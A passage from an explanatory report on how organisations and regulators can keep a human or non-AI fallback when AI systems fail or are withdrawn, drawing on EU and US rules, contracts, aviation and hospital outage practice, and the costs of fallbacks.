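| Stop controls, the provider's duty to correct or withdraw, and the user's duty to suspend | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| National authorities' power to order a withdrawal | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's power to request withdrawal of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
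| High-risk duties for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

National authorities can already order a company to withdraw an AI system, but only if the company breaks a rule now in force. Until December 2027, those rules are mostly the Act's bans and transparency requirements. The exemption for older systems also gives companies a reason to install new ones before then. A bank that installs a loan-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet the requirement for a stop button.

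None of these provisions requires a fallback. *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act mentions backup plans only as one way a provider may make a system robust. *Recital 75*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its operation safely, which is another off switch.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the people who oversee a system to be competent and trained. This helps a little, since someone who can spot a wrong benefits decision probably knows something about making a right one. But an official who checks 200 decisions a day can't make 200 a day from scratch, and the Act doesn't require her employer to keep enough staff to do so.

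With a 15-day limit, a European regulator could therefore be tempted to accept a quick correction, which the Act allows, when an agency has no replacement ready, as in Arkansas. Withdrawal would then leave claimants with nobody to assess them.

### What American agencies must do

In the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025), director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires American federal agencies to plan how they would suspend high-impact AI that performs badly until they have fixed it. If an agency can't reduce the risk enough, it must stop using the system. AI is high-impact if an agency relies mainly on its output for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

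Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they met the minimum requirements, such as testing a system before use and monitoring it afterwards, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The memo directs them to "safely discontinue" AI that doesn't comply, as quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The memo was evidently still in force in 2026, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) uses its definition of high-impact AI.

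An agency can waive a requirement if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical operations, though it must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly. The rule is therefore weakest for the agencies most locked in to AI, such as one that has dismissed all its caseworkers, because they can easily show that their operations would stop without the AI.

The memo also gives the public no rights, so a person who loses a benefit can't sue an agency for ignoring the memo. It covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to state programmes like the one in Arkansas.

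The 2024 memo that Vought's replaced came closer to requiring a fallback. It told agencies to let people opt out of some AI-assisted decisions and have a person decide instead, where practicable. Agencies would have needed staff who still did the work, even if few people opted out. Vought's memo keeps human review for people who appeal but drops the opt-out.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, gives broader advice. It advises organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for deactivating a system that doesn't work as intended, and to have procedures for retiring systems safely. It also advises them to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when planning how to manage risks. NIST's companion playbook suggests planning for backup systems that would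 keep the organisation running. Of the three sets of rules, only this voluntary one addresses what an organisation would return to.

### Contracts that allow an exit

Kroger's payment to Ocado and the Post Office's long dependence on Fujitsu both followed from contracts signed years earlier. A customer has the most bargaining power before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale. The customer can then ask for a fixed exit charge, copies of its data in a form other software can read, and help for whoever takes over the work.

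A contract clause that reduces the charge for leaving early has option value. If the clause would cut the charge by £40,000, and there is a one-in-four chance that the customer will want to leave early, it is worth up to £10,000 to the customer at signing.

Vought tells agencies to secure sufficient rights to government data and to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in. A companion memo on buying AI also addresses lock-in, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*.

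Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep tested exit plans for outside computer services, including AI, that support critical functions. A bank must identify an alternative and plan how it would move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house. The alternative doesn't have to be human, so a bank could satisfy the rule with a plan to switch from one AI supplier to another.

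Contract terms on data matter even to a customer that wants to return the work to people. If an insurer switches off the AI that handles its claims, its staff will inherit thousands of half-finished cases. They will need to know what each claimant has sent in, and what the system decided and why. At the Finnish accounting firm, staff worked out the old program's methods from client files they could still open. A contract that cut off access to those files would have made relearning the work much harder.

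### Running both methods for a while

The safest way to introduce a system is to keep running the old method alongside it and compare the results. England had two complete sets of A-level grades in 2020, so ministers could switch from one to the other within days. But running both methods on every case means paying for the work twice, so organisations rarely do it for long.

In 2016, Canada's federal government introduced a new payroll system, Phoenix, without any overlap with the old one. It had cancelled a planned pilot in one department and eliminated about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs, replacing them with a much smaller central staff. When Phoenix began to underpay, overpay or fail to pay large numbers of public servants, the government couldn't return to the old arrangement. It has since spent billions of dollars running and repairing Phoenix.

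A firm can keep a way back more cheaply by permanently leaving a small share of the work with people. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, which cost £30 each when a person handles them and £10 with AI. Automating every claim saves £2 million a year. Leaving 10,000 claims with ten experienced handlers reduces that saving by £200,000.

For that money the insurer gets ten handlers who can teach others. If each can train four recruits in two months, the insurer could have 50 handlers after two months and more than the 100 it needs after four, provided it can find recruits that fast. The first months would still be difficult because the handlers would do less of their own work while teaching. If the insurer had no handlers left, it would first have to find teachers.

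The insurer can learn more for the same £200,000 if it randomly chooses which claims people handle. It can then compare complaints, costs and mistakes in two similar groups of claims, and may find a fault that no individual customer could notice. A staged rollout, in which one office after another adopts the system, allows the same comparison, but only until the last office has switched.

### Flying by hand

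Airline pilots have dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying but pilots must take over when an autopilot fails. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, warned airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. It recommended that pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, such as when the pilots aren't busy.

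There is reasonable evidence that practice preserves manual skill. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The pilots hadn't been randomly assigned to their routes, but the differences between the two kinds of flying make practice the most likely explanation.

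Flying without automation takes more than skill at the controls. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation was on did better at these tasks. This suggests an office worker who returns to unaided work may remember how to fill in each form but struggle to decide which case needs attention.

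Hand flying during a normal flight costs an airline almost nothing. Practising emergencies costs more, because crews can do it safely only in a simulator. After a 2009 crash near Buffalo in which the pilots responded wrongly to a stall, the FAA adopted a rule requiring training in stalls and other emergencies, much of it flown by hand. In 2013 the agency estimated that the rule would cost airlines roughly $275 million to $350 million and bring benefits of almost $690 million, mostly by preventing accidents. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that it is hard to check whether the rule has brought these benefits.

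A clear recommendation to practice a skill doesn't guarantee that people will do so. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA couldn't determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

Airlines can also keep a human fallback more cheaply than most employers. They must have two pilots in the cockpit whatever the autopilot can do, so they already pay the people who would take over, and practice adds little to the cost. An insurer that has let its claims handlers go would have to pay their full wages as well as the cost of practice.

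### Hospitals without their computers

Hospitals that keep electronic records prepare for computer outages. During an outage, nurses switch to printed forms, runners carry test results between departments, and a separate computer may hold a recent read-only copy of patients' records. American law requires hospitals to back up these records and plan how critical work would continue in an emergency. Federal safety guides recommend keeping enough paper forms to last at least eight hours.

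Health care organisations are likely to need a way to work when their computer systems are down. Dean Sittig and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 50 large American health care organisations, and 70% had had at least one unplanned outage of more than eight hours in the previous three years. Three organisations reported that an outage, planned or unplanned, had led to a patient's injury.

Staff may fail to use a fallback procedure even when one exists. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 reports of patient safety incidents and found 76 connected with computer outages. In 35 of them, staff hadn't followed the outage procedure or there wasn't one. In 21, staff had carried it out successfully. The reports show that patients can come to harm even when staff follow the procedure, but they don't give the overall success rate, because nobody files an incident report when an outage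 goes smoothly.

Long outages are much harder to manage on paper. In October 2020 a cyberattack cut off the University of Vermont's hospitals from their electronic records for nearly a month. The main hospital had to postpone some cancer treatment, and its managers estimated the damage at about $1.5 million a day in extra costs and lost income. A ward can run on paper overnight, but a hospital that does so for a month gradually loses track of appointments, past test results and bills. A fallback designed for an outage of a few hours therefore can't be relied on for a permanent return to older methods.

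### What AI developers have promised

AI companies have made some promises about withdrawing models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, commits them to keeping severe risks from their most capable models at an acceptable level. If the risks become unacceptable, the companies must act, possibly by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. According to the European Parliament, the Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply with the AI Act. The companies mostly judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable, though the Commission can question their judgement.

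The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy was more specific. It said that if the company couldn't adequately protect a dangerous model, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the promise is better read as an example of what a developer can commit to than as a guarantee for customers today.

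Customers get firmer promises about routine retirements. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to keep the weights of all such models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore in principle bring an old model back, but the promise doesn't oblige it to run one for anyone.

Notice periods don't help in an emergency. When the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost them the same night. A developer that finds a dangerous fault should withdraw the model just as fast, so a responsible company can't promise 60 days' notice in every case.

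In an emergency, a developer can offer an older model, as the 2025 policy promised. This helps if the older model can do the customer's work, but not if it has the same fault or the customer has decided to stop using AI. None of these promises covers the cost of returning work to people, so customers have to budget for that themselves.

### Paying for a fallback that may never be used

Fallbacks cost money every year and mostly go unused. Paper forms go out of date, and experienced staff could be doing more productive work. A firm that pays for a fallback may also lose business to a rival that doesn't.

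Insurance has the same drawback, and people buy it because of what a rare loss would cost them. A fallback is worth keeping if

yearly cost of the fallback < chance of needing it in a year × loss it would prevent

If 70% of organisations have a long outage within three years, as in the hospital survey, and each year carries the same risk, the chance of one in any given year is roughly a third. Paper procedures that would save a hospital $600,000 in a long outage are then worth up to $200,000 a year. A fallback needed only once in 50 years is worth as much if it would prevent a loss of $10 million.

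The formula also shows when a fallback isn't needed. If a marketing department's AI stops working, the company can usually send its newsletter a week late, so keeping a spare writer would be wasteful. A hospital can likewise prepare paper forms for prescriptions but not for billing, which can wait.

For advanced AI, nobody knows the chance of failure very well, and a long quiet period makes it look lower than it is. A system with a one in 20 chance of failing badly each year still has a 60% chance of going ten years without a bad failure. A manager looking for savings in the eleventh year would see a decade of spending on a fallback that nobody had needed.

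An airline whose plane crashes loses passengers, money and its reputation, so it has good reason to pay for training. A benefits office doesn't suffer the consequences of its mistakes, so it will tend to spend too little on staff who could take over from an automated system. Regulators could require a fallback in such cases, much as European banks must already keep an exit plan.
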